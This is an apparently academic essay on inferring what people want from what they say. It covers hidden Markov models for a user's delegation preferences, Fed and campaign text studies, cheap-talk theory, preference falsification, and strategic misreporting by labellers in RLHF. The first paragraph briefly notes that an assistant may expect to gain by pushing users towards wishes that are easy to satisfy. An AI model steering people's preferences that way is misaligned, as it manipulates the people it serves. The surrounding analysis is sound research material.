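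Their framework also covers preferences that someone else has interfered with. Suppose the assistant shows Maria so many confirmation screens that she says "go ahead" just to get rid of them. She may now want to delegate, or she may still want to be asked and be acting against her own wishes. Both explanations fit her behaviour with and without the screens. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this ambiguity is dangerous, because an assistant that assigns even a small probability to the new wish being genuine may expect to do better by pushing people towards wishes that are easy to satisfy.

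### Does the argument apply to statements?

Speaking is a kind of action, so the theorem covers it. Maria's way of speaking, which turns what she wants into what she says, takes the place of the planner. For any preference, some way of speaking would produce her five statements. In the reversed explanation, Maria consistently says the opposite of what she wants.

But Maria didn't choose what her words mean. English speakers mostly say "ask me first" when they want to be asked, and if they generally said it when they wanted the opposite, its meaning would change. This gives the assistant a good reason to dismiss the reversed Maria. The reason still depends on a normative assumption that every listener makes, namely that Maria and everyone else mostly use words to express what they want.

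Shared meanings don't rule out the possibility that Maria says "ask me first" to look careful to her manager. She would still be using the words in their ordinary sense, because otherwise they wouldn't have that effect. Shared meanings therefore exclude the strangest explanations of a series of statements but not the common ones.

The assistant also knows less than the observer in the theorem, who already knows everything the person would do. It has only five statements, and it could learn a lot from finding out who was reading along each week. Some ambiguity would remain even then. If Maria says "ask" only when her manager is present, she may be saying it for the manager's benefit, or she may really want more checks while the manager is watching, and her statements would be the same either way.

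### Central bankers and a changing economy

A change in circumstances can also look like a change in preference. A central banker who starts to talk more about inflation may have come to care more about it, or inflation may have risen. In *A Textual Taylor Rule*, Baerg and Lowe tried to separate the two for members of the Fed's rate-setting committee.

They started from the Taylor rule, a guideline that the economist John Taylor published in 1993:

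r = π + ½y + ½(π − 2) + 2

Here r is the recommended interest rate, π is inflation over the past year, and y is the percentage by which output exceeds its target. Collecting terms gives r = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y. If inflation rises from 2% to 4% while output is on target, the recommended rate rises from 4% to 7%, even though the weights of 1.5 and 0.5 stay the same. The recommended rate resembles Maria's latent preference, which can change with circumstances, while the weights are closer to her underlying values.

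Baerg and Lowe let the weights on inflation (β₁) and output (β₂) differ between members, and define a member's position as log(β₁/β₂), which is high for hawks. Votes are weak evidence of these weights because members usually vote with the majority. Of 255 votes between 2005 and 2008, only seven were dissents, and Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed cast four of them.

They therefore used transcripts of 24 meetings. A topic model that recognises phrases as well as single words sorted the members' language into 25 topics. Baerg and Lowe kept one topic on inflation and three on output and unemployment. If p is the share of inflation language in what member i says on these topics at meeting t, then

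log [ p / (1 − p) ] = a + sᵢ + mₜ

The meeting effect mₜ captures whatever made everyone talk more about inflation that day, and sᵢ is the member's position.

For example, suppose a hawk's language is 75% about inflation and another member's is 50%, or odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 1. Then inflation rises and the shares become 86% and 67%, or odds of 6 to 1 and 2 to 1. Both members' odds have doubled, so the model attributes the change to the meeting. The hawk's odds are still three times the other member's, so their relative positions haven't changed. If the hawk's odds had instead risen to 12 to 1, the extra doubling would have to come from something particular to the hawk.

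Comparing speakers who face the same events removes the effects of those events, but it can't detect a change that everyone shares. If all the members came to care more about inflation in the same year, the meeting effects would absorb that change. The model also gives each member a single position, sᵢ, for the whole period, so it would average a member's views from before and after a change of mind. Tracking the change would require letting sᵢ vary over time.

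The model's main assumption is that members talk most about what they care about most. Lacker's record casts doubt on this. He voted for higher rates four times in 2006, yet his estimated position is close to the middle. Baerg and Lowe suggest that votes exaggerate how much he differed from his colleagues. But in December 2006 he mentioned his earlier worries about inflation, said "I won't belabor those again today", and moved on to the economy in his district. The model counts this as less concern about inflation, but he may just have seen no need to repeat himself.

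Other measures give mixed support for the text-based estimates. These estimates correlate at 0.50 with a newspaper's ranking of eight members, while positions inferred from actual and implied votes correlate at 0.72 with it. The newspaper may also have relied on votes, which would favour the vote-based measure. The text-based and vote-based positions are practically uncorrelated with each other (−0.06).

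Members also face different circumstances. Baerg and Lowe found that regional bank presidents talked less about inflation, relative to output and unemployment, when unemployment in their district was high. Their odds of talking about inflation were about 22% lower for each percentage point by which district unemployment exceeded the national rate. The model of members' positions doesn't include district unemployment, so a president whose district had high unemployment throughout the period would look like a dove, even with the same priorities as everyone else.

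### Presidential candidates and a changing audience

The Fed also offers evidence about audiences. Most regional presidents take turns voting on a fixed calendar but speak at every meeting. Baerg and Lowe found that the odds of objecting to the wording of the committee's public statement were about half as high for members who had a vote that year. Since members don't choose when to vote, a change in their preferences is an unlikely cause. However, the comparison includes members who always vote, such as the governors in Washington, and they may object less for other reasons. Comparing the same presidents in their voting and non-voting years would be more convincing.

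Presidential candidates face a different audience once they win their party's nomination. In *Etch-a-Sketching*, Acree, Gross and colleagues (2018) argue that candidates can then sound more moderate without changing their policies, by emphasising different issues and choosing different words.

The team applied its 2013 campaign-speech model, with a revised set of books and magazines as the source of ideological phrases, to 779 speeches by 17 candidates. It predicted that Barack Obama and John McCain would moderate their language in 2008, and Romney in 2012. Obama would have little reason to do so in 2012, because voters already knew him. The table shows the estimated share of each candidate's speech in each kind of language:

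| Candidate and campaign | Left | Right | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2008 primary | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Obama, 2008 general | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| McCain, 2008 primary | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| McCain, 2008 general | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| Romney, 2012 primary | 33% | 59% | 8% |
| Romney, 2012 general | 48% | 49% | 3% |
| Obama, 2012 general | 56% | 43% | 1% |

All the predictions held, and the model gave each of the three shifts a probability of at least 0.99. These probabilities account for uncertainty within the model, but not for the possibility that it measures the wrong thing.

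One reason for doubt is that politicians' names, which distorted the 2013 results, may also have affected the 2018 study. Its phrases most typical of the right still include "John McCain" and "Sarah Palin", and those most typical of the left include "Mitt Romney". Attacking his opponents by name would therefore tend to make Obama sound more right-wing in 2008 and more left-wing in 2012, which is the contrast the team predicted. The names probably don't explain all of it, because McCain's name added four percentage points to Obama's share for the right in the 2013 study, whereas that share rose by twelve points in the 2018 study.

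Events changed along with the audience. Obama mentioned small businesses 8 times in the primary and 114 times in the general election, and his mentions of the middle class rose from 18 to 134. But the financial crisis came to a head in September 2008, and he would probably have talked more about the economy that autumn whoever was listening. The spring of 2008 offers a better comparison, because Obama and McCain faced the same events but only McCain had moved on to a general-election audience. McCain had secured his nomination by early March, while Obama was still competing for his until June.

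To check whether the candidates had changed their policies, Acree and colleagues read what they said about health care, immigration, taxes, abortion and the environment. They found no reversals, though the speeches contained few outright policy statements. Romney often spoke about abortion in the primary but only twice in the general election. McCain kept his position on border security but began to describe immigrants as "God's children".

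This pattern fits a change of audience better than a change of mind, but it isn't conclusive. Experiments the team cites show that voters distrust candidates who reverse a position. So a candidate who really had become more moderate would also have reason to keep the old policies and change the words.

### Recording the circumstances

If the assistant knows when Maria's manager was reading along, it can include this in the model. Statisticians call such a recorded circumstance a covariate. Let xₜ be 1 in weeks when the manager is reading along and 0 otherwise. The emission probabilities can then depend on it:

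log [ bⱼ("ask" | xₜ) / bⱼ("go ahead" | xₜ) ] = μⱼ + δⱼ · xₜ

Here μⱼ describes how Maria talks in state j when she is alone, and δⱼ is the effect of her manager. Suppose that with the manager reading along, a delegating Maria says "ask" half the time and "go ahead" only 20% of the time, while a cautious Maria talks as she always does. If the manager was reading along in weeks one and two and not afterwards, the same five statements give quite different results:

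| | Manager ignored | Manager included |
|---|---|---|
| Became delegating in week 3 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Delegating throughout | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Delegating in week 3 (filtered) | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Delegating in week 5 (filtered) | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The most probable history is now that Maria never changed her mind. The assistant would already be above its 0.8 threshold in week three.

These results depend on an invented value for the manager's effect, which the assistant couldn't have learned from these five weeks. The manager stopped reading along just when Maria started to say "go ahead", so a change of audience and a change of mind would look alike. To estimate δⱼ, the assistant needs a record in which the manager sometimes reads along and sometimes doesn't, while Maria's preference probably stays the same. It could also create this variation by asking Maria the same question once in a shared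 thread and once in private.

Covariates can also affect the transition probabilities. Maria might have a 10% chance of becoming cautious in an ordinary week but a 40% chance after a booking mistake. A covariate should affect the transition probabilities if it changes what she wants, and the emission probabilities if it changes only what she says. The modeller has to decide which applies. The record can sometimes help, because a new preference should outlast the event that caused it, while an effect on her speech should end when the manager leaves. But if she really wants more checks only while the manager is there, the two versions of the model again make nearly the same predictions.

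### Combining words with votes

Actions can provide a second source of evidence about the same preference. Kim, Londregan and Ratkovic (2017), in *Estimating Spatial Preferences from Votes and Text*, combined US senators' votes with their speeches from 1997 to 2012. In a version with one dimension, senator l has a position xₗ that affects both:

tendency to vote for proposal p = cₗ + bₚ + a · xₗ · gₚ + noise

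emphasis on term w = c′ₗ + b′w + a · xₗ · g′w + noise

The c terms account for senators who vote yes more often or talk more than others. The b terms account for proposals that are popular with everyone and for topical words and phrases, such as "mortgage-backed securities" in 2009. The g terms measure how strongly a proposal, word or phrase separates one side from the other. A change in situation that all senators share should therefore affect b′w but not the senators' relative positions.

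With votes alone, the model found one dimension, which closely matched standard left–right scores. When words and votes had equal weight, it found a second, with party leaders at one end and ordinary members at the other. Leaders use more of the language of running the Senate, such as requests for committees to meet. The model represents this as a difference in preference, although much of it presumably results from leaders' duties. A senator who became a party leader could therefore seem to have changed preferences when only their duties had changed.

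Kim and colleagues assume that senators vote and speak as if they sincerely held their positions. They write that what a senator says "may in fact be a tissue of lies", provided that it is consistent. They also assume that word meanings and the senators' preferences stay fixed during the period under study, and they would be less comfortable applying the method to judges, who probably change their views.

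Because words and votes share a position, the model can't show directly that a senator's words have moved while the votes have not. To detect a change of audience, a researcher would need to estimate separate positions for words and votes and compare them over time. If only the words moved, a new audience would be the more likely explanation. If both moved, a change of preference would be more plausible, though pressure from party leaders could affect both. This comparison also needs votes that reveal something about individual preferences. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (Vafa, Naidu and Blei, 2020) placed politicians on a scale from progressive to moderate using only their tweets. Its method can therefore be used to study people who don't vote in a legislature, but it can't compare their words with votes. The Fed's votes are nearly unanimous, so comparing words with them wouldn't help much either.

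Maria's approvals could serve as her votes. Suppose that, whoever is reading along, she approves a booking without opening the details 80% of the time if she is delegating and 20% of the time if she is cautious. If she approves one booking unopened in each of weeks one and two, those approvals are 16 times as likely if she is delegating. In the original model, her two "ask"s are 36 times as likely if she is cautious, so the combined evidence still favours caution by about two to one (ignoring any change of mind between the two weeks). If the model also includes the manager, the two "ask"s favour caution by only 1.44 to 1, and the combined evidence favours delegating by about eleven to one. But Maria would also approve bookings unopened if she were late for a train, so the assistant has to assume that she had time to look.

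## How do incentives shape what people say they want?

A person who knows that a statement will affect a decision has a reason to choose it for its effect. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can still learn from such a person. Their model concerns cheap talk, in which the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. The listener knows the direction of the speaker's bias and interprets her words accordingly.

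### How much survives when talk is cheap

Suppose the finance department at Maria's company sets her travel budget each month. Only Maria knows her need, θ, which is equally likely to be any amount between €0 and €1,000. The department wants to give her exactly what she needs, but she wants €100 more. If y is the budget, and y and θ are both in thousands of euros, the department's loss is (y − θ)² and Maria's is (y − θ − b)², where b, her bias, is 0.1.

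Maria can't credibly name an exact figure. If the department believed her, she would add €100, and if it learned to subtract €100, she would add €200. A vaguer message can survive, because a big exaggeration might get her more than she wants. Suppose she only says which of N ranges her need falls in, with boundaries 0 = a₀ < a₁ < … < a_N = 1. The department then grants the midpoint of that range. If her need lies exactly on a boundary, she must be indifferent between the ranges on either side, since otherwise people just next to the boundary would claim the wrong one. The amount she wants there, aᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

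aᵢ + b = ½ · [ (aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

Rearranging gives

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each range is wider than the one below it by 4b. Together the ranges must fill the whole interval, so

N · a₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The first range has a positive width only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With b = 0.1, the left side of that condition is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so there can be at most two messages. The boundary between them is at (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. Maria gets €150 if she says she needs less than €300, and €650 if she says she needs more. If she needs exactly €300, she wants €400, which is €250 away from both budgets.

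A boundary at €500 would give the department more information, but people who needed slightly less than that would still claim the upper range. Someone who needed €490 would want €590, which is closer to the upper budget of €750 than to the lower one of €250. As the bias grows, the boundary moves down, and at b = 0.25 it reaches zero. From there on, everyone would claim the upper range, so the message would carry no information. A smaller bias allows more detail, with three possible messages at €80 and four at €40.

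Maria doesn't gain from this on average. Her average budget is €500, the same as her average need, because the department allows for her bias. She would be better off if she could commit to telling the truth, since the budget would then always be €100 below what she wants, rather than off by varying and often larger amounts. Crawford and Sobel show that before the speaker learns her need, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. But there is always also an equilibrium in which the listener ignores whatever the speaker says.

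Speakers don't necessarily behave as the equilibrium predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) put eight language models in the speaker's position and recorded 39,569 messages. By default, the models named the true value plus their bias, and a listener who had learned the pattern could subtract the bias. Some models could also calculate the equilibrium ranges once they knew how many there were. Using those ranges raised the speaker's loss in 29 of 32 test conditions, because the listener had already adapted to the speaker and vagueness only added error. The experiment didn't cover situations where vagueness helps the speaker.

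### From incentives to emission probabilities

In a hidden Markov model, this kind of incentive makes the emission probabilities of different states more alike. Suppose Maria wants to look careful, so when she is delegating she says "ask" with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, and "go ahead" with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6. When she is cautious, she still says "ask" with probability 0.6 and "go ahead" with probability 0.1. An "ask" now favours caution by 1.5 to 1, down from 6 to 1. A "go ahead" still favours delegating by 3 to 1, because she says it against her incentive.

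If the assistant accounts for this habit, its estimates from her first five statements change most in the early weeks. After two "ask" statements, the filtered probability that she is delegating is 0.33 rather than 0.04. By week five it is 0.81, slightly below the original 0.85.

An assistant that doesn't know about the habit can become confidently wrong. Suppose Maria wants to delegate for all fifty weeks and says "ask" 20 times, "go ahead" 15 times and something neutral 15 times, as the new probabilities predict. If the assistant assumes her preference never changes and uses the old emission probabilities, the five extra "ask"s give odds of 6⁵, or 7,776 to 1, in favour of caution. With the correct probabilities, the same record gives odds of about 4,300 to 1 in favour of delegating. Another fifty weeks would make the assistant far more confident in the wrong answer. If it allowed for changes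 of mind, it would be less certain, but it would report changes that never happened.

Expectation-maximisation could learn the correct probabilities from a long enough record if Maria's habit stayed the same. But a strategic speaker, unlike a source of random coding mistakes, changes what she says in response to how the listener interprets her, so the emission probabilities depend partly on how the assistant uses them. If the assistant started to discount "ask", Maria would have to insist if she really wanted to be asked, and she might then also insist if she only wanted to look careful.

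### When central bankers learned of the transcripts

In 1993, incentives changed unusually fast at the Fed, the US central bank. Since the 1970s, staff had taped the meetings of its rate-setting committee, the FOMC, to help them write the minutes. Members believed staff then erased the tapes. That October, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and members took it for granted that their future words would become public too.

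Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared the four years before this with the four years after, for the 19 members serving at the time. They separated the discussion of the economy, which members prepare in advance, from the discussion of policy, which Greenspan opened with his own proposal and which is more spontaneous. The table shows the average change per member:

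| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Statements | −10% | −15.7% |
| Questions | −2.5% | −29.4% |
| Numbers quoted | +53.2% | +44.6% |

The drops in the number of statements and questions in the economic discussion could easily be due to chance, but all four changes in the policy discussion are statistically significant. Members spoke less often but for longer, and asked each other fewer questions. Greenspan had warned Congress of something like this, saying that publication would leave only bland pronouncements on the record.

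These averages have other possible explanations. After 1993 the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections. The economy also changed, which changed what members had to discuss. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared new members with experienced ones in the same meetings. Outsiders know less about a new member's ability, so a public record can help or hurt that member's reputation more.

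New members did react more strongly. A new member cut back on statements and questions in the policy discussion more than a colleague with twenty more years at the Fed did. The extra drop was 34% of the earlier average for statements and 52% for questions. New members also quoted more numbers. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, they found none of these effects.

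The evidence that new members hid their disagreement is weaker. Hansen and colleagues estimated the probability of dissent from the topics members raised, and found that the probability of no dissent rose by 3.5% more for new members than for experienced ones. When they instead used a record of dissent that other researchers had compiled by reading the transcripts, the effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

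Publication may also have improved what members said. In the economic discussion, new members began to cite more data and cover a wider range of topics, relative to their colleagues. The topics they raised also became better predictors of what others, including Greenspan, would talk about later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was probably at least as important as the loss from conformity. But members can bring better information about the economy and still be less frank about which interest rate they want.

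A researcher who fits a hidden Markov model to the whole period with one set of emission probabilities could mistake the new caution for a move towards the chairman's views. The researcher could let the emission probabilities change in November 1993, but a real change of preference at that date would then be hard to detect. Comparing new and experienced members helps, because there is no obvious reason why a change in the economy would have made only new members ask fewer questions.

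### Speaking to voters and voting with the party

Presidential candidates adjust their language when their audience changes after the primaries, but legislators often have two audiences at once. Their party cares most about how they vote, and their voters may hear what they say. *Estimating Intra-Party Preferences* (Schwarz, Traber and Benoit, 2015) compares legislators' speeches with their votes in a Swiss debate on nuclear energy in 2002 and 2003. Parliament held 66 recorded votes on the bill, and the paper analyses 275 speeches by 30 German-speaking members.

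Switzerland suits this comparison because party leaders have little control over who speaks. Any member can propose an amendment and then has five minutes to defend it. In some other parliaments, leaders can keep dissenters from speaking, so the speeches would make a party look more united than it is.

The researchers placed each member on a line from anti-nuclear to pro-nuclear, once using their votes and once using how often they used different words. The two sets of positions correlate at 0.94. They differed mainly within the two left-wing parties, whose members voted almost identically but spoke quite differently.

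Local opinion helps to explain what members said in the debate. Two months later, Swiss voters rejected a nuclear phase-out, with support ranging from 23% in the canton of Aargau, home to three of the country's five reactors, to 52% in Basel-Stadt. Among members with the same party and voting record, those from cantons with more support for the phase-out sounded more anti-nuclear, by 0.016 on the speech scale for each percentage point of support. The difference between Aargau and Basel-Stadt amounts to about 0.46, roughly half the estimated gap between Social Democrats and Christian Democrats who vote alike. With only 30 speakers, this estimate is very uncertain, and the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large. Local opinion had no significant effect on members' votes.

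Schwarz and colleagues interpret this as members voting with their party and speaking to their constituents. If so, neither votes nor speeches directly measure what a member wants. But members may also share the opinions common where they live, in which case the speeches reveal sincere differences that party unity hides. Vocabulary is also an imperfect guide, because a left-wing member who attacks nuclear power in the technical and economic language of its supporters would appear closer to them.

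The high correlation supports using speeches to tell which side a member is on. It gives less support for using them to track small changes in the member's views, because a shift in local opinion could change the speeches as much as a modest change of mind would.

### What people hide from others

Social pressure can also lead people to misstate what they want because of what they think others will accept, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) argues that the practice reinforces itself, because each person who hides an opinion makes it look rarer and so riskier for the next person to voice. It can also collapse quickly, as in Eastern Europe in 1989, when open protest showed people who had kept quiet that many others agreed with them. A model that read only public statements would have inferred a mass change of preference within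 weeks, although many people had changed only what they dared to say.

Researchers use list experiments to try to measure falsification without asking anyone to admit to it. They give one random group a list of, say, four harmless statements and ask each person how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group sees the same list plus one sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about half of the people agree with the sensitive one.

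Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 to test whether Vladimir Putin's high approval ratings were real. Their lists put his support at roughly 80%, within ten percentage points of the figure from direct questions. They concluded that the ratings were largely sincere. Placebo lists suggested that the method may slightly understate support.

A gap of that size can still matter for the emission probabilities. Suppose 88% of people say they support a leader, 80% really do, and all real supporters say so. The other 8% of people come from the 20% who don't support him, so 40% of non-supporters are pretending. A statement of support is then only 2.5 times as likely from a supporter as from a non-supporter. A list experiment also can't identify who is pretending, because it gives totals for a group.

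### Saying one would pay

People also misstate what they want when nothing obvious is at stake. They say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real, which economists call hypothetical bias. In Schmidt and Bijmolt's 2020 meta-analysis of 77 studies of consumer goods, the average overstatement was 21%. Asking people directly what they would pay was more accurate than inferring it from hypothetical choices between products, although many marketing researchers had assumed the opposite.

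People may overstate what they would pay partly for strategic reasons. Someone who hopes that a company will make a product can say "I'd pay €60" without committing to buy it. But the same person has a reason to name a low figure if the company is about to set the price. People overstate on average, which suggests that the incentive to name a low figure doesn't dominate, but the average doesn't show how much of the overstatement comes from strategy rather than politeness or honest misjudgment.

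An average overstatement of 21% across studies doesn't justify dividing any one person's answers by 1.21, because that person may overstate by half or not at all. As with a biased coder, a constant overstatement would matter little for tracking change, but Maria's will probably vary if she answers some questions idly and others when she is close to buying something.

### People who know that a system is learning

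Users of recommender systems can see that their behaviour affects what they are recommended next. Cen and colleagues built a music player to test whether knowing this changes how people behave. Participants who were told that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who were told it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapt to algorithms in daily life, and some said they ignore content they like so that they don't get too much of it.

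Pressing "like" more often because the system learns from it isn't dishonest, and may even make a person's tastes clearer. But if a user skips a song she enjoys, a system that takes the skip at face value will infer that she dislikes it. She misreports because she expects the system to overreact to an honest signal, not because she is competing with anyone. A system that reacted more moderately would probably get more honest signals.

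Competition enters when several people train the same system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to estimate a reward function that the system then tries to maximise. Suppose Maria shares her assistant with a colleague. She cares only about speed and he cares only about record-keeping. The assistant can work in a balanced way, worth 0.5 on both counts, or in a quick way, worth 0.75 for speed and nothing for records. It adds up what the two of them report:

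| | Balanced way | Quick way | Assistant chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report truthfully | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | Balanced |
| Maria claims to dislike record-keeping | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | Quick |

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for combining labellers' preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that a labeller can sometimes gain by misreporting. In one of the paper's examples, a labeller who lies raises her own benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces her colleague's from 0.5 to zero. For one of the two methods, a single strategic labeller can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by claiming to care strongly about something that none of the labellers cares about.

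Ordinary reward learning has a similar weakness. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), when labellers differ in ways the system doesn't record, it in effect combines their comparisons by a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose three labellers rank A over B over C, and two rank B over A over C. With two points for first place and one for second, A beats B by 8 to 7. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A last, A falls to 6 and B wins. Someone who saw only the comparisons would notice nothing unusual.

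Expectation-maximisation (EM) doesn't solve this problem. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) observes that existing methods for weighting workers' feedback, including EM-based ones, largely assume that workers report truthfully. A worker could gain a high weight by answering honestly on questions that don't matter to them, then use that weight to lie on the few that do. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead uses performance gaps between models to filter and weight feedback from unvetted users. This should help against careless users, but a strategic user can pass the filter by answering carefully except where lying benefits them.

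### What it costs to make honesty pay

Developers could choose a strategyproof method, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit in the worst case. With ten labellers, that is 10%. More data doesn't raise this limit, because it holds even if the system learns each person's reported preferences perfectly.

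The proof turns each method into a voting rule. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. A rule that follows one voter does badly when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and a rule limited to two options does badly when both are nearly worthless to everyone.

Picking a voter at random is fairer than always following the same one, and it gives people no reason to lie, because a person's report matters only if the system picks them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) includes random dictatorships of this kind among the strategyproof rules it studies. Random dictatorships can still miss good compromises. Suppose ten people each have a favourite that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while an eleventh option is worth 0.9 to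 everybody. A random dictator would choose their own favourite, for an average benefit of 0.1.

Developers can do better if they know more about the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others, and they replace the average of the labellers' preferences with the median. If five people want spending limits of €10, €20, €30, €40 and €50, both the average and the median are €30. The person who wants €50 can raise the average to €50 by asking for €150, but they can't raise the median.

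Because the system has to estimate preferences from a limited number of comparisons, even the median leaves a small incentive to lie. For a labeller who makes n comparisons, where d is the number of features, the most they can gain is proportional to

κ · √(d/n)

Here κ is larger when the labeller's comparisons leave some possible behaviours poorly covered. Four times as many comparisons would halve the possible gain. The shortfall from the best possible average benefit, ignoring logarithmic factors, is at most proportional to

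√(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n)

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The first term is the cost of using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as the number of labellers grows. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of labellers, so each of them has to supply more comparisons. The first term also shrinks only if the median approaches the average. If a minority felt much more strongly than everyone else, the median would ignore the strength of their feelings however many labellers there were.

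Some systems may not face this trade-off. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties whose preferences repeatedly shape what a system produces, and proves that neither can gain by misreporting, whatever the other reports. The theorem applies only to that model's way of combining preferences, so it doesn't contradict the results above. Even if both parties report honestly, the process can still give one of them more influence.

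All these problems come from combining different people's preferences. If the assistant learns from Maria alone and acts only for her, lying to it would only make it serve her worse. She would have a reason to mislead it if it also answered to her employer, or if other people could read what she told it.

### When strategic speech still informs

Cheap talk is one extreme, and models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie are the other. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places most real communication between the two. People can lie, but doing so may require forged receipts, risk their job or just make them uncomfortable.

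A penalty for lying can make exaggeration harmless to the listener. Suppose that if Maria overstates her need by x, she incurs a penalty of x², on the same scale as her other losses. The finance department expects her to add €100 and subtracts it. If she added nothing, she would get €200 less than she wants. If she added €200, she would get what she wants but incur a large penalty. Her best choice is to add exactly €100, so the department subtracts the right amount and learns her true need. She incurs the penalty and gains nothing from exaggerating, but if she stopped, the department would still subtract €100.

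If lying cost her less, she would exaggerate more before further exaggeration stopped benefiting her. At a tenth of the cost, the figure would be €1,000. If the form had a maximum, the people with the greatest needs would then all claim it, and the department could no longer tell them apart. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) studies speakers who can combine cheap talk with messages that are costly to falsify. As that cost becomes small, the model approaches pure cheap talk.

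Statements can be more informative when the speaker and listener share more interests, even if lying carries no penalty. In Maria's case, reducing the bias from €100 to €40 allows four messages instead of two. An assistant that mainly serves its principal should therefore get fairly detailed statements from her on most subjects, and less detail on the few where she and another reader want different things. The assistant could estimate separate emission probabilities for those few subjects instead of distrusting everything she says.

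A listener who hears repeated statements can also limit how often a person makes each claim. The finance department can let Maria claim the higher budget in only five months out of ten. She would then save those claims for the months when she needs the most, so the department could use the more informative boundary at €500, which didn't hold when she reported on only one month. Jackson and Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking many decisions in this way can remove most of the incentive to lie. But the listener must know how often high needs occur, which is harder if Maria's needs are changing. If she starts to travel more, a fixed quota would force her to understate her needs.

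A reputation for consistency has a similar drawback. A politician who would lose votes by reversing a position has good reason to think before taking one, so the first statement is stronger evidence than it would be if reversals had no penalty. But the same penalty discourages the politician from announcing a real change of mind, so later statements are less useful for detecting one.

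## How complete and stable are people's statements of what they want?

Suppose now that Maria is sincere, with no manager to impress and no budget to win. Her statements can still mislead the assistant because she sometimes misspeaks, leaves out what seems obvious to her, and may not have decided what she wants on some questions.

### Three kinds of revision

A sincere person may revise a statement because she misspoke, because she has learned a fact that changes how to get what she wants, or because she now wants something different. Any of these could lead Maria to say "ask me first" a few weeks after saying "just book it".

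If Maria's "just book it" was a slip, she will usually correct it soon and refer back to what she said ("I meant the restaurant, not the flights"). Her statements before and after the slip will agree with each other but not with it, so a hidden Markov model can detect it even without a correction. If she had said "ask", "ask", "go ahead", "ask", "ask", the smoothed probability that she was delegating in week three would be 0.13, compared with the filtered 0.48.

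Suppose instead that Maria learns that her airline has stopped giving refunds, and asks to see flights before the assistant books them. She still wants to avoid expensive mistakes, but letting the assistant book flights alone is now more likely to lead to one. Her instructions should change soon after the news, and only where they depended on her belief that flights were refundable, so she would still let the assistant book restaurants. If the airline brought refunds back, she would probably return to her old instruction.

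Maria may instead have come to enjoy planning her trips. She would then want to see the restaurants too, whether or not anyone gives refunds. This kind of change can happen without any news. The reasons she gives would also change, from "because you got the dates wrong" to "because I like choosing".

The model treats the airline's new policy and Maria's new pleasure in planning alike, as a lasting switch from delegating to cautious. An assistant is more likely to distinguish the two causes if it records the news and tracks flights and restaurants separately. It can also ask Maria whether she would still want to see the flights if the tickets were refundable. Her answer would be a guess about a situation she isn't in, but it would at least address whether the policy explains the change.

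All this assumes that Maria had a preference in week three, which she either stated correctly or didn't. Survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about how often such assumptions are true.

### Is there a preference to report?

In January 1980 and again in June, interviewers asked the same sample of Americans whether the government should provide fewer services in order to spend less. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports that only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. About 5% of the sample went from wanting cuts to wanting to keep services as they were, and another 5% went the other way, so these changes would not show up in the totals.

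The political scientist Philip Converse had found similar instability in interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the dispute that followed. Answers two years apart correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5. Converse doubted that people were really changing their minds, because the total giving each answer barely moved, so a great many changes would have had to cancel each other out. Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart, even though people had had more time to change their minds.

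Converse concluded that many people had no attitude to report. In his "black-and-white" model, some people have a fixed attitude and the rest pick an answer at random, perhaps to be polite or to hide their ignorance. Under this model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. This held almost perfectly for a question about power and housing. The model fit the other questions closely, but some people may really have changed their attitudes on them.

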